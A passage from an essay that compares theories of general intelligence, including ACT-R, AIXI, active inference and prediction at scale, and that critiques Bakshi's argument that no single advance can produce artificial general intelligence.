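ACT-R specifies how long each mental step takes and predicts timing more exactly than the other theories do, but the marks for cognitive architectures don't reflect this precision. ACT-R also builds in a little exploration, because random variation in how it chooses rules occasionally leads it to try less successful ones. The mark for learning isn't higher because, as Anderson and Lebiere accepted, a modeller has to specify more in ACT-R than in a connectionist model before learning can take over.

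Wang's theory is rated "builds it in" for adaptation, its main subject, because he defines intelligence as adaptation, and a definition can't explain why the thing it defines exists. The theory does better on goals because it shows how limited resources make them drift, although the first goals still have to come from outside.

Like cognitive architectures, prediction at scale has no "silent" marks, but six of its nine marks are "exhibits it". Training gives a network a reason to form reusable concepts, but the theory still gets a low mark for unfamiliar tasks because it doesn't predict how well a model will do on them. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from very low to nearly perfect in about a year, and the theory would have fit either result at either date. Adaptation gets a better mark because the theory explains both why models adapt within a conversation and why they lose what they learned when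 it ends. The mark for abilities rising together applies only to AI models, not to people.

Chollet's account leaves the most phenomena unaddressed, mainly because he set out to measure intelligence rather than explain every part of it. Its rating for abilities rising together is "builds it in" because it assumes that a system that learns efficiently in one area will do so in others.

Uneven ability is a weak test of the theories. Five of them derive it, mostly from the unsurprising idea that ability depends on practice. Limited resources are a stronger test, because no theory derives how an agent should think when its resources are limited. Resource-rational analysis comes closest, but it isn't a theory of the whole mind.

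### Whether one theory could cover the list

Combining the theories with the best mark in each row would lose some of those marks. Universal artificial intelligence, for example, derives learning from an agent, AIXI, that considers every program. No agent with limited resources could do this, so adding ACT-R's limits to AIXI would remove the assumption that its proofs rely on.

Hongbin Wang and two colleagues made a related objection to the Newell Test. Connectionism and ACT-R both did badly on self-awareness and evolution, so a hybrid of the two would probably do badly on them as well. Researchers could add a separate theory of each, but Newell had wanted to avoid separate theories.

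Anderson and Lebiere replied to their critics by distinguishing two meanings of "unified". A theory can be unitary, meaning that it explains everything from the same few principles, or integrated, meaning that it explains how different parts work together in one brain. McClelland's connectionism was meant to be unitary, ACT-R is meant to be integrated, and Soar was meant to be both. Anderson and Lebiere doubted that a unitary theory of the mind was any more likely than a single set of principles for breathing and digestion. Their comparison is a reason not to assume that one equation underlies everything on the list, though it isn't decisive, because breathing and digestion both depend on the same cell chemistry.

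Three of the seven theories make a unifying claim, and each unifies something different. Universal artificial intelligence provides one standard for the best possible action. Active inference describes perception, learning and action with related equations. Prediction at scale offers one way of producing many abilities. Any of these could succeed without the others, so an argument against one may not affect the rest.

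### The case against a single advance

Bakshi argues that no such unification can be enough. He thinks his 23 constraints belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another, so neither a single architectural advance nor scaling alone can produce artificial general intelligence.

Bakshi adapts an argument that Jerry Fodor made in 1974. Coins, cheques and entries in a bank's computer are all money, but they share no physical property that makes them money. A law about money therefore can't be reduced to a simple law of physics, even though every payment is a physical event. Bakshi admits that he is extending the argument by analogy, since Fodor was writing about sciences, not requirements for intelligence.

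He then arranges six constraints as a ladder: symbol grounding, causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission, institutional intelligence (the ability to take part in rule-governed institutions), and incentive compatibility (the ability to deal with agents who have private information and different aims). He argues that an agent could master each one and still lack the next. For example, an agent could connect every symbol to the world but notice only which things occur together, and not know what would happen if it intervened.

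Bakshi also makes predictions, including these:

- Progress on symbol grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning. A strong correlation between the two across families of leading models would refute this.
- Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning. If causal reasoning is as closely related to cultural transmission as institutional intelligence is, the prediction fails.
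- No single advance will produce proportional gains on both embodied and non-embodied reasoning within one generation of models. One release that did so, with the same connections and no task-specific training, would refute this.
- Systems trained with incentive-compatible objectives will coordinate with other agents better than systems of equal scale trained without them. Equal or worse coordination would count against this.

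The strong correlation between scores on nearly all AI benchmarks already casts some doubt on the first prediction. But a correlation between two abilities wouldn't show that one produces the other, because better training could improve both. Bakshi proposes comparing families of models because individual models often share data and design, but different families share much of their data too. The third prediction, by contrast, would still hold if a release greatly improved both kinds of reasoning but by different proportions, even though one advance had helped with both. The fourth is easy to satisfy because most theories would predict that training for a skill improves it.

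The main flaw in the argument is that irreducibility shows only that the constraints need separate explanations, while Bakshi needs them to have separate causes to show that no single advance can be enough. For example, nobody can explain a pupil's exam results in the vocabulary of chemistry, but adding iodine to salt, a chemical change, affects those results in places where diets lack iodine, because it prevents intellectual disability. The steps of the ladder have the same weakness. An agent could conceivably have grounded symbols without causal reasoning, but a single training method might still produce both.

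Bakshi supports the argument with evidence that progress rarely transfers, and says that advances in language models haven't produced advances in robot control. But he also describes OpenVLA and pi-0, robot-control systems that start from models trained on text and images and then learn from recordings of robots moving. He objects that they learn concepts from language first and connect them to a body later, the reverse of what children do. The order may affect whether they understand what they are doing, but in making this objection he concedes that progress with language models carried over to robots.

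Other evidence is more favourable to him. He cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning produced large gains in the areas that training covered, but that these gains often disappeared outside them. In other work, though, rewarding beneficial behaviour led to improvements well beyond the situations used in training. Whether a particular advance transfers therefore has to be settled by experiment rather than by the philosophical argument.

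The argument does succeed against a weaker claim, that high scores on one kind of task are enough to show general intelligence. It also succeeds for the constraints that depend on an agent's surroundings, because no change inside a model can give it other people to learn from or a legal system to take part in. But a child on a deserted island would lack these too, so their absence is a poor reason to think that the model's architecture is at fault.

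The argument affects the three unifying claims differently. Universal artificial intelligence is compatible with it, because AIXI doesn't need to reduce law to physics. AIXI can treat a court as another part of the environment to predict, although the theory explains nothing specific about courts. Irreducibility limits what active inference can explain. A modeller can describe a trader as reducing expected free energy, but still needs economics to specify the trader's beliefs about prices and other people's motives. Prediction at scale is the least affected, because it is mainly a claim about how to produce abilities. Training on text could give a model a working knowledge of both contract law and chemistry, even if no theory explains one in terms of the other.
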